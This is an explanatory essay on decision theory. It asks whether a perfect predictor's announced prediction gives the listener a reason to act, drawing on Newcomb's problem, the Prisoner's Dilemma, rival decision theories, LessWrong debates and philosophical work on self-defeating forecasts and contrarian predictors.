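# Whether a perfect predictor's announcement binds the agent who hears it

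## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Many of its test cases feature a perfect predictor, an imagined being, usually called Omega, that foresees without error what people will do. In the best-known cases, Omega does not reveal its prediction. In a smaller group, the agent hears Omega's statement about what she or someone else is about to do, and then she acts.

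The case to keep in mind is a Prisoner's Dilemma. You and an opponent, Agent X, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. You will not meet again and you care only about your own score. The scores are these, yours first:

| | X cooperates | X defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever X does, you score more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if X cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if X defects. The same is true for X, but if you both defect you get 1 each, instead of the 3 each you would get by both cooperating. This is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose Omega appears before you have chosen and says, "X will make the same move as you." This rules out the outcomes worth 5 and 0 to you, and you would much prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But X's move may have been fixed long ago for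 reasons unrelated to you (X might be a piece of paper marked "Defect"), and it is hard to see how Omega's remark could change it.

The problem is puzzling only if Omega's announcements can be trusted. *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, a 2010 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines Omega as a predictor that makes no mistakes, does not lie and bears you no malice. One commenter thought malice was irrelevant as long as Omega is honest and the problem specifies its behaviour exactly, since you then need not wonder about its motives. *Perfect Predictor*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that the name sometimes covers a predictor that is only almost perfect. Because the difference matters, this report uses "Omega" to mean an infallible predictor unless it states an error rate.

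People have objected to the idea of a perfect predictor on grounds of physics and of free will. The entry answers them by supposing that the agent is a computer program and that the predictor, Omega, has both the program's source code and the input it is about to receive. A hardware fault could still make the prediction wrong, but the idealisation is no longer far-fetched.

### What Omega can announce

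The predictor may announce X's move, for example "X will defect." This looks like ordinary information about the world. You can still choose either act, and you now know which column of the table you are in.

The announcement may instead concern the relation between the two moves, as in "X will make the same move as you." You then learn that your row and X's column will match, but not which column you are in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised one of the decision theories described below, raised this case in a reply to Gary Drescher's 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. He thought the announcement did not by itself show that you should cooperate, but several later commenters thought it plainly did.

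The announcement may also concern your own move. In *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, Omega appears and says it has predicted that you will give it $5. There is no opponent and no game. Of your two options, giving the $5 or refusing, only giving it is now compatible with what you have heard.

Any two of these three announcements imply the third. For example, "X will defect" and "X will make the same move as you" together imply "you will defect". So if you already know that X is your twin, an opponent who runs the same decision procedure on the same information, then a statement about X's move is also a statement about yours, even if it seemed to leave you free.

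Discussions often conflate several questions about an agent who has heard an announcement. The $5 case is the simplest, so it serves as the example here.

If Omega has said that you will pay, and Omega is never wrong, then you will pay. The post gives the same answer, and its reason is that Omega would not have made the prediction if you were going to refuse.

Nothing in the story makes you pay. In the comments, Yudkowsky warned the post's author against picturing the prediction as causing the act. The reasoning should go the other way: if you are likely to pay, Omega will predict that you pay.

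The announcement doesn't include a reason to pay. The post allows for one in the background, such as a long argument for paying or a promise of $10 in return, but then your reason is the argument or the $10 rather than the announcement.

An early commenter blamed the puzzlement on the wording "What do you do?". Under the set-up you will pay, but the question implies that whether you pay is still open and that you have all the relevant facts. Readers therefore picture a stranger asking for $5 and reply that they would walk away. That answer is sensible for a stranger, but the set-up rules out walking away.

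When Omega announces "X will make the same move as you," it does not tell you which move that will be, so there is little to say about whether you will act as announced. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether the announcement gives you a reason to cooperate.

### Five decision theories

How much weight an agent should give an announcement depends on how she should compare her acts, and decision theorists disagree about that. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper, is the standard illustration of this disagreement. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Omega has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

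In the transparent-box version, you can see into both boxes. Omega fills the large box if and only if it predicts that you would take it alone on seeing the million inside. If you see the million, you can infer that Omega expects you to leave the $1,000 behind, which is very close to hearing an announcement about your own move.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argued that, apart from inessential details, each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and he gets a million if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. One way to predict what you will do is to watch a replica of you in a replica of your situation, and a fellow prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one.

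All the theories below evaluate an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. They differ over which probabilities to use, and updateless decision theory evaluates whole strategies instead of single acts.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your choice cannot affect a box that Omega has already filled or left empty, so CDT evaluates both acts using the same probability, *q*, that the million is there. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*. Lewis held this view however reliable the predictor might be. He also thought it rational to defect even against a partner who was certain to decide as you do. An agent who follows CDT also takes both boxes in the transparent version. Since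 Omega foresees this, the agent will find the large box empty and get $1,000.

According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything you know. You evaluate each act using the probability that the million is there *given* that you perform that act. Suppose that Omega is right with probability *a* whichever choice you make. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *a*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) + $1,000, so taking one box is better when *a* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis derived this threshold and remarked that it is not a high standard. The threshold is higher with the scores in the table above. If X matches your move with probability *a*, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth *a* + 5(1 − *a*), so cooperating is better only when *a* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

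When the boxes are transparent, EDT switches to recommending that you take both. Once you have seen the million, neither act is evidence about whether it is there, and taking both gets you $1,000 more. But if Omega is strictly infallible, the event "the box is full and you take both" has probability zero, and a probability conditional on such an event has no standard definition. The usual verdict therefore depends on an unstated assumption that Omega does err, though very rarely. The same problem affects every question about announcements.

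According to Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT), as summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), you should choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation that you implement, together with every other instance and simulation of it. He illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know that the one on Venus does too, although no signal has passed between them, because both are working out the same sum. Omega's simulation of you likewise runs the same computation as you do, so if yours returns "one box", the simulation's does too, and the million is in the box. For the same reason, according to the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the theory yields mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. What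 TDT recommends therefore depends on which other computations count as depending on yours, and the 2009 summary lists computations "uncertainly correlated to other computations" among the parts still incomplete.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky later set out with Nate Soares, keeps the central idea. An FDT agent asks what would be true if her decision procedure returned a given act. For every act except the one the procedure actually returns, she is supposing something mathematically false, much like supposing that 123 × 456 had a different product. She takes only the large box even when she can see the million, because Omega made its prediction by working out what her procedure returns when she sees it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this advice insane, along with FDT's advice to cooperate with a twin. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*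 (Altair 2023) argues, by contrast, that CDT and EDT fail systematically on problems of this family and that TDT is the remedy. A causal theorist like Lewis would reject that charge, since he thinks that taking the thousand leaves you a thousand dollars better off whether or not the million is there.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai describes the agent as a program with access to its own source code and to a string of data that contains all its memories and perceptions. The agent decides by choosing an output string. According to a commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, TDT picks an action in each state of knowledge, whereas UDT picks a whole strategy, which is a function from states of knowledge to actions. The commenter found the idea rather empty as it stood because it gives little guidance on how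 to choose the strategy.

### Policies

A policy is a strategy that specifies what the agent would do after each announcement she might hear. If Omega, the predictor, may announce either "you will cooperate" or "you will defect", and the agent can cooperate or defect in response to either, she has four possible policies.

| Policy | On hearing "you will cooperate" | On hearing "you will defect" |
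|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Conform | Cooperate | Defect |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate |

The transparent boxes show what an agent gains by thinking in policies. An agent who would take only the large box if it is full gets the million, whatever they would do if it were empty. An agent who would always take both boxes finds the large one empty and gets $1,000. An agent who would take both if the large box is full, but only the large box if it is empty, gets nothing. Judged before you look, the best policies are those that take only the large box when it is full, and under UDT you follow one of them even after you have looked. Under CDT and EDT, you take the sight of the million as given and choose the best action from there.

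A policy specifies a response to every possible observation, including observations the agent will never make. This helps with a question about what Omega predicts. An Alignment Forum entry raises it with the case of a traveller dying in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she will pay $100 once they reach town. If the driver is a perfect predictor, a traveller who would never pay never reaches town, so it is unclear what the driver has predicted she would do there. Supposing that she is in town contradicts the setup, and anything follows from a contradiction. The entry suggests that the driver predicts how she would respond to an input, the information that she is in town, and that this response can exist even if she never gets there.

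Policies also matter to announcements because the way you react to a prediction you know about helps determine which prediction you hear. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments to *My Fundamental Question About Omega*. He imagined telling someone that he is good at predicting people, that he is truthful, and that he predicts they will give him $5. They would give him nothing, and since he knows this, he will not make the prediction. If people did pay in such circumstances, he might well make such predictions.

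Philosophers had already debated what revealed predictions imply for determinism. The version with Omega and Agent X grew out of the LessWrong discussions of timeless decision theory that began in 2009. Yudkowsky brought up the "same move" announcement as a side issue, to test a rule for deciding when one computation depends on another. People were still commenting on the thread in June 2011, and the participants never agreed on whether to cooperate.

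## The view that you will do as predicted but have no reason to

The $5 case comes from MrHen, a LessWrong user. One claim kept coming up while he worked on the mathematics of Newcomb's problem, and he wrote a separate post about it because he expected people to object.

MrHen argued that you will pay because a refusal would make an infallible predictor wrong. He thought this argument should be "completely uninteresting" and that it amounted to saying you will pay Omega if you have a good reason to.

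He foresaw the objection that no perfect predictor could make this prediction, since you would never hand over the money. He answered that you only need to think of one situation in which you would have a good reason to pay. Omega would turn up in that situation, having already taken into account any arguing you do before paying.

In the comments he set out the possibilities. Let X be the claim that you will pay if Omega appears, says it has predicted X, and asks for the money. X is true or false, and Omega appears or stays away. The set-up excludes only one of the four combinations, the one in which X is false and Omega appears anyway. So if Omega is standing in front of you, X is true. MrHen worried that X mentions itself, but another commenter replied that self-reference of this kind can be harmless, as it is in a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. (For some agents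 no such announcement would come true, but the $5 case assumes that you are not one of them.)

Another objection was that Omega might have to lie to make its prediction. To find out how you will react to the announcement, Omega might run a perfect simulation in which a simulated Omega makes the announcement to a simulated you. One commenter argued that the simulated Omega is lying, because at that point Omega has not yet predicted anything. MrHen disagreed, arguing that if you plan today to say "it is Thursday" tomorrow, you are not lying today. Yudkowsky pointed out that Omega may not need a simulation, since he himself could tell without one that you would accept a million dollars if Omega offered it.

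A commenter called Cyan then asked whether Omega has lied to simulated people who tell it to get lost. Another participant thought it had, and suggested stipulating only that Omega will not lie to you during the experiment. A simulated person who refuses to pay has heard a false announcement, so if Omega's honesty does not extend to its simulations, you can't be sure that you will pay unless you are sure that you are not in one.

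### Necessity and scope

The sentence "If Omega has predicted that you will pay, you *must* pay" can make two different claims, and the word "must" makes the prediction sound like a force acting on you. Here P means "Omega predicts that you will pay", A means "you pay", → means "if … then", and □ means "necessarily".

1. □(P → A): necessarily, if Omega predicts that you will pay, you pay.
2. P → □A: if Omega predicts that you will pay, then you pay necessarily.

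The first claim is what infallibility means. The second is that the payment itself could not have failed to happen. The first does not imply the second, because the first can be true when the second is false. Suppose that things could go in only two ways. Either Omega predicts that you will pay and you pay, or Omega makes no such prediction and you keep your money. The first claim is true, because neither possibility contains the prediction without the payment. But if Omega does predict your payment and you pay, the second claim is false, because things could have gone the other way and you would have kept your money.

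The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* illustrates the same mistake with a gardener, Diane. It is necessarily true that if she planted only six rosebushes, she planted fewer than eight. But the fact that she planted six doesn't mean she couldn't have planted eight or more. Swartz (1993) explains that some writers call this error the modal scope fallacy because it applies "necessarily" only to the second half of the conditional instead of the whole.

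Once Omega has made the prediction, the first claim implies only A, that you will pay. To reach □A, you would also need □P, that Omega could not have predicted anything else, and nothing in the story supports that.

There is a better argument for compulsion, and it does not make this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), in its revision of February 2026, gives it for an infallible God and a ringing telephone. Adapted to Omega, it runs as follows:

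1. Yesterday Omega infallibly predicted that you would pay.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what happened yesterday.
3. So nobody can now do anything about Omega's having made the prediction.
4. Necessarily, if Omega made the prediction, you pay.
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact necessitates another, then nobody can do anything about the other.
6. So nobody can now do anything about your paying.

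In this argument, your payment is necessary because the past is fixed, so pointing out the scope error does not answer it. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers agree that this argument, or one close to it, is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

Many have disputed the second premise. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham held that it does not apply to all of the past. Some facts about the past, such as the fact that you have just visited Paris for the last time, are partly about the future. His followers call these "soft" facts and include God's past beliefs about your future acts among them. An announcement seems harder to treat this way than a silent belief, since it is a sound you have already heard. Peter van Inwagen imagined a similar case, a stone slab inscribed with the prediction that he will answer the phone at a particular time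 and date. He used it against philosophers who try to save free will by placing God's knowledge outside time.

Another reply goes back to Origen of Alexandria, who wrote that God knows of an event beforehand because it is going to happen, rather than the event happening because God knows of it. Yudkowsky gave MrHen similar advice about which way to draw the arrow between the prediction and the act. Modern defenders add that the past is fixed only where it does not depend on what you are about to do. Their critics answer that this assumes you can do otherwise, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a bank teller whose alarm sends its signal back in time, so that the police are already on their way because she is about to press the button. Apparently she can still leave it alone only if the system has malfunctioned, which an infallible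 predictor never does.

Philosophers have not settled whether the argument from the fixed past works. Even if it does, and your payment is unavoidable, that gives you no reason to pay. Someone who has fallen off a ladder cannot avoid hitting the ground, but this gives her no reason to hit it.

### What the announcement is evidence for

The clearest statement of this view came from a commenter who imagined hearing that Omega would soon predict that you will pay. The commenter argued that you should then think it much more likely that you will pay, and should expect something to give you a compelling reason to do so. If nothing does, the announcement alone gives you no reason to pay.

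The thread gives two examples of what might lead someone to pay. Someone amazed by a being that materialised out of thin air would probably pay to stay on its good side. A man who had resolved to say yes to everything would pay too, and Omega would appear only to people like that. Both would have just as good a motive to pay if Omega had asked for the money without predicting anything.

Morendil, who blamed the puzzlement on the words "What do you do?", added that they prompt you to imagine the scene, and that if you can picture yourself defying Omega, you will want to give that answer. He compared Newcomb's problem to a puzzle about strings of letters. B stands for the box with $1 million, Z stands for the same box when it is empty, and an optional D adds $1,000. The number in front is how many boxes you take. Without any constraint, the best string is 2BD. A perfect predictor rules out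 2BD and 1Z, which leaves 2ZD and 1B, and 1B is worth more. If you do the same with the $5 problem, only one string remains, so you have nothing to compare.

Morendil later withdrew nearly all of his original comment. He said he had not understood Newcomb's problem when he wrote it, and he called his description of the problem an "evidentialist" mistake. His remark about the wording does not depend on that description. It explains why people say they would refuse, but it doesn't show what to do in a problem where more than one option remains.

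One commenter explained how the prediction can match the act without causing it. Certain factors, F, influence your decision, and Omega's prediction depends on the same factors. The two agree because they have a common source, and all the causes run forwards in time. The commenter also noticed that once Omega tells you the prediction, the telling becomes one of the factors in F. Omega therefore has to predict what you will do *after hearing the prediction*, which is why Yudkowsky said that how you react to a known prediction determines which one you hear. If you would laugh at the request, the prediction that you will comply would be false, so Omega will not announce it.

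Another participant derived the same result with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let A be "you pay" and O be "Omega asks", where asking includes announcing the prediction. Then

P(A | O) = P(O | A) × P(A) / [P(O | A) × P(A) + P(O | not-A) × P(not-A)].

A is best read as "you would pay if Omega asked", since nobody pays Omega unasked. A perfect predictor never asks someone who would refuse, so P(O | not-A) is zero. The second term in the denominator is therefore zero, which makes the denominator equal to the numerator, so P(A | O) = 1.

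An invented example shows how little we can infer about you from this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are willing to pay, and Omega asks only ten of those 50. All ten pay, so Omega's record is perfect, but the proportion of people willing to pay is still 5 per cent, as it was before Omega chose whom to ask. The participant who did the derivation concluded that it restricts whom Omega asks without restricting whether you pay. If nobody were willing to pay, Omega would ask nobody, and the formula would give zero divided by zero.

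This is the scope distinction again, in the language of probability. P(A | O) = 1 describes how asking and paying go together, and it is compatible with any value of P(A) above zero. The result also answers a worry that Omega could use such announcements as a money pump, a way of draining someone's cash by repeating the same trick. Omega can collect only from people who would pay on hearing the announcement, and announcing a prediction does not add anyone to their number. (The derivation needs the zero. If Omega sometimes errs, your own intention to refuse is evidence that you are looking at one of its errors.)

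### Paying out of fear

One commenter said the announcement felt like a mugging and he would have paid at once. He knew he would hand over the money eventually, and he did not want it to happen through "some unforeseeable process" such as an epileptic seizure or a lightning strike.

He sharpened the case by adding a time limit. Omega says you will pay within one minute. You are determined not to, perhaps out of curiosity about what will happen. As the seconds pass you should grow more worried, because you *will* pay, and the less time remains, the more drastic the thing that changes your mind will have to be. Omega has not promised that you will be safe, and it might not even be the cause of any harm. It may have come to you because it foresaw that you were about to suffer brain damage.

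This does look like a reason to pay that arises from the announcement. If the $5 is gone either way, holding out saves nothing and may end very badly for you. How good a reason it is depends on the decision theory. Given that you will pay within the minute, still having the money at the fifty-ninth second makes it likely that something violent is about to happen, so an agent who follows EDT should pay early. But holding out does not cause a seizure, and paying early will not stop one that is already on its way. Under CDT, you have a reason to pay only if something would harm you *because* you held out. In that case you are facing a threat, and you have merely learned of it from the announcement.

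The commenter also claimed that his reasoning applied however accurate Omega was. That seems wrong. If Omega can make mistakes, the money may still be in your pocket at the fifty-ninth second simply because Omega's prediction was wrong.

Yudkowsky answered that someone who reasons this way is much more likely to hear the announcement, "for no better reason" than being frightened enough to pay. Another participant added that the mugging results from the kind of person you are. Omega can make a bare demand if that is enough to scare you into paying, but if you would pay only when happy to do so, Omega can ask you only then.

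The frightened commenter accepted all this but did not change his mind. He pointed out that people do not always do what they have resolved to do, and that a sudden brain haemorrhage during the conversation could override any resolution. He asked what people would actually do if Omega appeared at that moment and gave them one minute. One replied that he would try to get Omega to teach him psychology, and would pay nothing if it refused to answer.

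Yudkowsky's answer is a good reason not to become a person who pays out of fear. It is less useful to someone who has already heard the announcement, since she can no longer avoid being asked. Her resolve to refuse makes a visit from Omega unlikely, but if Omega has come anyway, then by hypothesis something will overcome that resolve.

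## When a prediction can stay true after it is announced

As the $5 case showed, which announcements you can hear depends on how you would react to them. A simple equation expresses the condition.

Let *a* be the move that Omega announces and *r*(*a*) the move you would make on hearing it. "You will do *a*" comes true only if

*r*(*a*) = *a*.

An announcement is *stable* if it is still true after you have heard it and reacted. Your policy is a function from announcements to moves, so the stable announcements are its fixed points, the values that the function leaves unchanged.

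The four policies for the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in how many predictions are stable, meaning that they stay true after Omega announces them to you. If you always cooperate, only "you will cooperate" is stable, and if you always defect, only "you will defect" is. If you do whatever Omega predicts, both are stable. If you do the opposite, neither is, so Omega cannot truthfully tell you what you will do.

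An announcement about Agent X affects X's move through yours. Suppose *g*(*m*) is the move X makes when you make move *m*. On hearing "X will do *y*", you do *r*(*y*), and X then does *g*(*r*(*y*)), so the announcement is stable only if *g*(*r*(*y*)) = *y*. The table shows which moves Omega can truthfully announce for X. "Conform" now means making the move Omega has announced for X, and "do the opposite" means making the other one.

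| Your policy | X is your twin | X always defects | X does the opposite of what you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Conform | Either | Defect | Neither |
| Do the opposite | Neither | Defect | Either |

If X is your twin, announcing X's move has the same results as announcing your own. If X is a constant opponent, such as a piece of paper marked "Defect", the announcement "X will defect" stays true however you react. If X reverses your move, the predictor can truthfully announce X's move even to a contrarian agent. When she is told that X will cooperate, she defects, so X cooperates as announced.

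The announcement "X will make the same move as you" doesn't specify a move, so the condition is different. If you would respond with move *m*, the announcement is true only if *g*(*m*) = *m*. A twin meets this condition whatever you do. The piece of paper meets it only if you respond by defecting, so Omega can't make this announcement about the paper to anyone who would respond by cooperating.

The condition for a stable announcement doesn't determine how you should choose. Someone who always cooperates and someone who always defects each have one stable announcement, so both satisfy the condition. It also doesn't require Omega to make an announcement, even when one would stay true.

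### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Social scientists faced the same problem long before anyone wrote about Omega, because a published forecast can change the behaviour it describes. The philosopher Michael Scriven, whose paper *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) began from such cases, gave the pollster George Gallup's "Dewey will win" as an example of a forecast that defeats itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, argued that this effect does not by itself rule out a correct public forecast about the people who will read it, although some people concluded that it does.

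Their arguments use a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. The simplest case concerns a function *f* that takes every number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, then *f*(*p*) = *p* for at least one *p*. This is because the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. Since the difference also has no jumps, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

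Suppose, to take an invented election, that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every four points by which a forecast puts her above 50 per cent, she loses one point to her rival, and she gains at the same rate if the forecast puts her below 50. In percentages, the reaction is

*f*(*p*) = 60 − (*p* − 50)/4.

A candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate's share falls by 2.5 points to 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 57.5% also fails, because the candidate would then get about 58.1%. But a forecast of 58% is correct, because publishing it lowers the candidate's share by two points, from 60% to 58%. This forecast is the solution to *p* = *f*(*p*), where *f*(*p*) is the share the candidate gets when the pollster publishes *p*.

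The pollster needs to know how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one, but Scriven pointed out that voters usually know neither. He also gave a counterexample to the idea that a correct forecast always exists. To illustrate it with our own numbers, suppose 58 per cent of voters support a candidate, but ten percentage points of that support switch to the underdog if a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50 gives her 48 per cent, and any forecast of 50 or below gives her 58, so no forecast comes true. The theorem does not apply because the reaction jumps at 50. Scriven found such a jump highly plausible, since the predicted winner changes at 50 per cent. A correct forecast is still possible only if too few people switch to overturn the majority.

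Jordan (1980) narrowed the result further in *On the predictability of economic events*, which studied economies whose members act under uncertainty and believe the public prediction. Jordan found that unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

If an outcome's probability depends on the prediction, a single jump in that probability can leave no prediction that is correct. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a LessWrong puzzle, Omega foresees your final estimate, *p*, of the probability that a monkey with a cymbal is in the first of two boxes. Omega then puts the monkey in the first box with probability *p*/2, unless *p* is 0, in which case it always puts it there. If you estimate 40 per cent, the correct probability is 20 per cent. Only 0 equals half of itself, but if you estimate 0, the correct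 probability is 1, so every estimate is wrong.

When an act is yes-or-no, there may be no prediction that stays true once it is announced. If 0 stands for defecting and 1 for cooperating, the contrarian's policy is *r*(*a*) = 1 − *a*. Its only fixed point between 0 and 1 is ½, but the agent cannot half cooperate. Exact election forecasts can fail for the same reason. Suppose a candidate will get 5,000 votes from everyone else, and one remaining voter wants to prove the forecast wrong. He votes for her if the forecast is 5,000 and stays at home if it is 5,001. No exact forecast stays true once it is announced, but a forecast of "about 5,000" is true whether or not he votes.

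If the agent can toss a coin, Omega might announce a probability instead of a move. Scriven thought a contrarian could falsify statistical predictions as easily as others, by choosing an option 100 − *r* per cent of the time when told she will choose it *r* per cent of the time. But this rule fails at 50 per cent, where the two figures are the same, so an announcement that she will cooperate with probability one half comes true. To falsify every announced probability, she needs a rule with a jump, such as always cooperating when the announced probability of cooperation is one half or less and always defecting when it is more.

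### A contrarian device in a deterministic world

Contrarians pose a sharper puzzle if the world is deterministic, so that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. A predictor that knows the laws and the state, and can calculate without limit, should be able to work out anything. Suppose it faces a box with a red light and a green light. When someone types in a prediction of which light will come on, the box turns on the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls this a perfectly mundane type of machine, and anyone who can write a short computer program can make one. If the predictor has to type in its own prediction, the box will make that prediction false, even though the predictor should be able to work out which light will come on. Philosophers call this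 the paradox of predictability.

Scriven used an experiment on himself to argue that a contrarian need not do as predicted, even if the predictor knows everything about him. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied an omniscient psychologist's announcement at least once. He admitted that the feat was fairly trivial, since it requires only turning left on hearing "right" and right on hearing "left".

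Scriven wanted to prove a stronger claim that did not depend on an announcement. His contrarian knows what data the predictor has and can work out whatever follows from it. If the data implied that she would choose a particular option, she would find this out and choose a different one. He concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none at all. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. Secrecy would not help the predictor, because there would be no correct prediction to keep secret.

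Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) identifies a gap in this proof. The paper accepts that a contrarian who hears the prediction will violate it. But if she has to work out the prediction herself, the proof works only if both she and the predictor have time to finish, and the more either calculates, the more time the other needs. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other spends. Then they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts her correctly, and if only she finishes, the predictor has to guess.

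For any given predictor there may be a contrarian who can outpace it, but there may also be another predictor who can outpace that contrarian. Scriven needed a contrarian whom no predictor could outpace, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that such a contrarian exists. Giving her unlimited time does not help, since a predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might calculate forever. Their reply is compatible with an Omega that predicts contrarians in secret, as long as it can do more calculation than the contrarians can.

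Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, removed the race by making the predictor reveal its answer. The predictor must print a number *P*, either 0 or 1. The agent then has time to react before choosing a number *A*, also 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but a contrarian agent makes *A* = not-*P*, so the predictor would have to solve *P* = not-*P*. This equation has no solution, so more knowledge or speed would not help. They presented this partly as a correction of Lewis and Richardson, but it does not refute them, because Lewis and Richardson had already granted the case in which the agent hears the prediction.

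Everything in the story is determined. Suppose that the predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. Then it will print 0 and the contrarian will choose 1. Everyone can know this in advance, including the predictor, but it can't print 1 and be right, because the contrarian would then choose 0. Rummens and Cuypers use this case against Scriven, who had argued that the data cannot imply a true prediction. Here the data imply that the contrarian will choose 1.

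They also covered the opposite kind of agent, a "fatalist" who always does what the revealed prediction says. For the fatalist the equation is *P* = *P*, so either prediction comes true. They thought this was an exception and that situations of the general form *P* = *f*(*P*) mostly have no solution. That is too pessimistic for a choice between two acts, where only the contrarian's policy, out of four possible ones, lacks a stable announcement. Even people who ignore predictions have one. A long series of predictions is harder to satisfy. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a "book of life", imagined by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which correctly tells a man's whole future even though he reads it. Every entry he reads must stay true after he reads it, so a single contrarian response would make the book wrong.

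### Why knowing the answer is not enough

Logically, no predictor can reveal a true prediction to a working contrarian device. Philosophers still disagree about why a predictor that knows everything would fail, and the proposed explanations matter for what sort of being Omega could be.

Rummens and Cuypers trace the failure to the fact that a printed prediction is itself a physical event. The laws and the initial state determine both what the predictor prints and what the agent does. An observer outside the universe, whose prediction has no effect on anything in it, can look at what the agent does and match the prediction to it. A predictor inside the universe is right only if the laws and the initial state make its printout match the agent's action, and nothing guarantees that they do. For practical purposes, we can often ignore our own influence. An astronomer's calculations have some gravitational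 effect on Jupiter, but not enough to spoil a prediction of its orbit.

Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that such a predictor could exist. In both Newtonian physics and special relativity, a predictor inside the universe cannot gather enough information to guarantee its forecast. In Newtonian physics, a complete list of past events does not entail what happens next unless you add that nothing else exists, because an unlisted object could still exert a force. Nobody inside the universe can establish that nothing else exists by collecting particular facts. In special relativity, an event can be influenced only by events from which light could have reached it in time, and more events can influence a later event than an earlier one. Influences that had not reached the predictor when it made its announcement can therefore still reach the box before it lights up.

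In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that a predictor could get the missing information by luck. Suppose it has collected every fact about some past moment and guesses that there are no others. If the guess is right, its calculation from the laws should give the right colour, but the box will make the prediction false. Ismael has explained why the predictor cannot *know* enough, but the puzzle only requires the predictor to be right about the facts. Dorst adds that some simpler deterministic universes might let an inhabitant learn the whole state. One could be a finite grid of cells with labelled edges, where each cell's state depends on its neighbours a moment before. A patient inhabitant could visit every cell.

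Dorst's own solution, which Ismael had defended in an earlier book, relies on a view of the laws of nature called Humeanism. On this view, laws summarise everything that happens rather than making it happen. When the box falsifies a prediction, that event is part of the history that the laws summarise. So if the predictor had the right facts and calculated correctly, it was wrong about the laws. On rival views, the laws are already there to be discovered, and Dorst thinks defenders of these views can only insist that the predictor must somehow have got the laws wrong.

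Dorst acknowledges that this explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about what the box will do. It therefore requires a view of time on which the future does not exist, and Humeans do not usually hold such a view. It also fits awkwardly with Omega, because if there is no fact yet about what you will do, it is hard to say what Omega foresees.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that no such remedy is necessary. They take the sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow" and add that, as a result of hearing the prediction, you will choose not to. The combination is incoherent, and you can see this without knowing any physics. They also argue that a being that receives information from the future, without calculating anything, cannot reveal a correct prediction to a contrarian either, even if the world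 is not deterministic. Dorst grants that there may be nothing more to explain, but would still prefer an explanation, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem holds.

Garrett and Joaquin's answer seems sufficient for puzzles about Omega. Omega's foresight is stipulated in these puzzles and its source is left unspecified, so a physical limit on what a predictor can learn does not settle them. The mismatch between the announcement and the reaction remains no matter how Omega gets its information.

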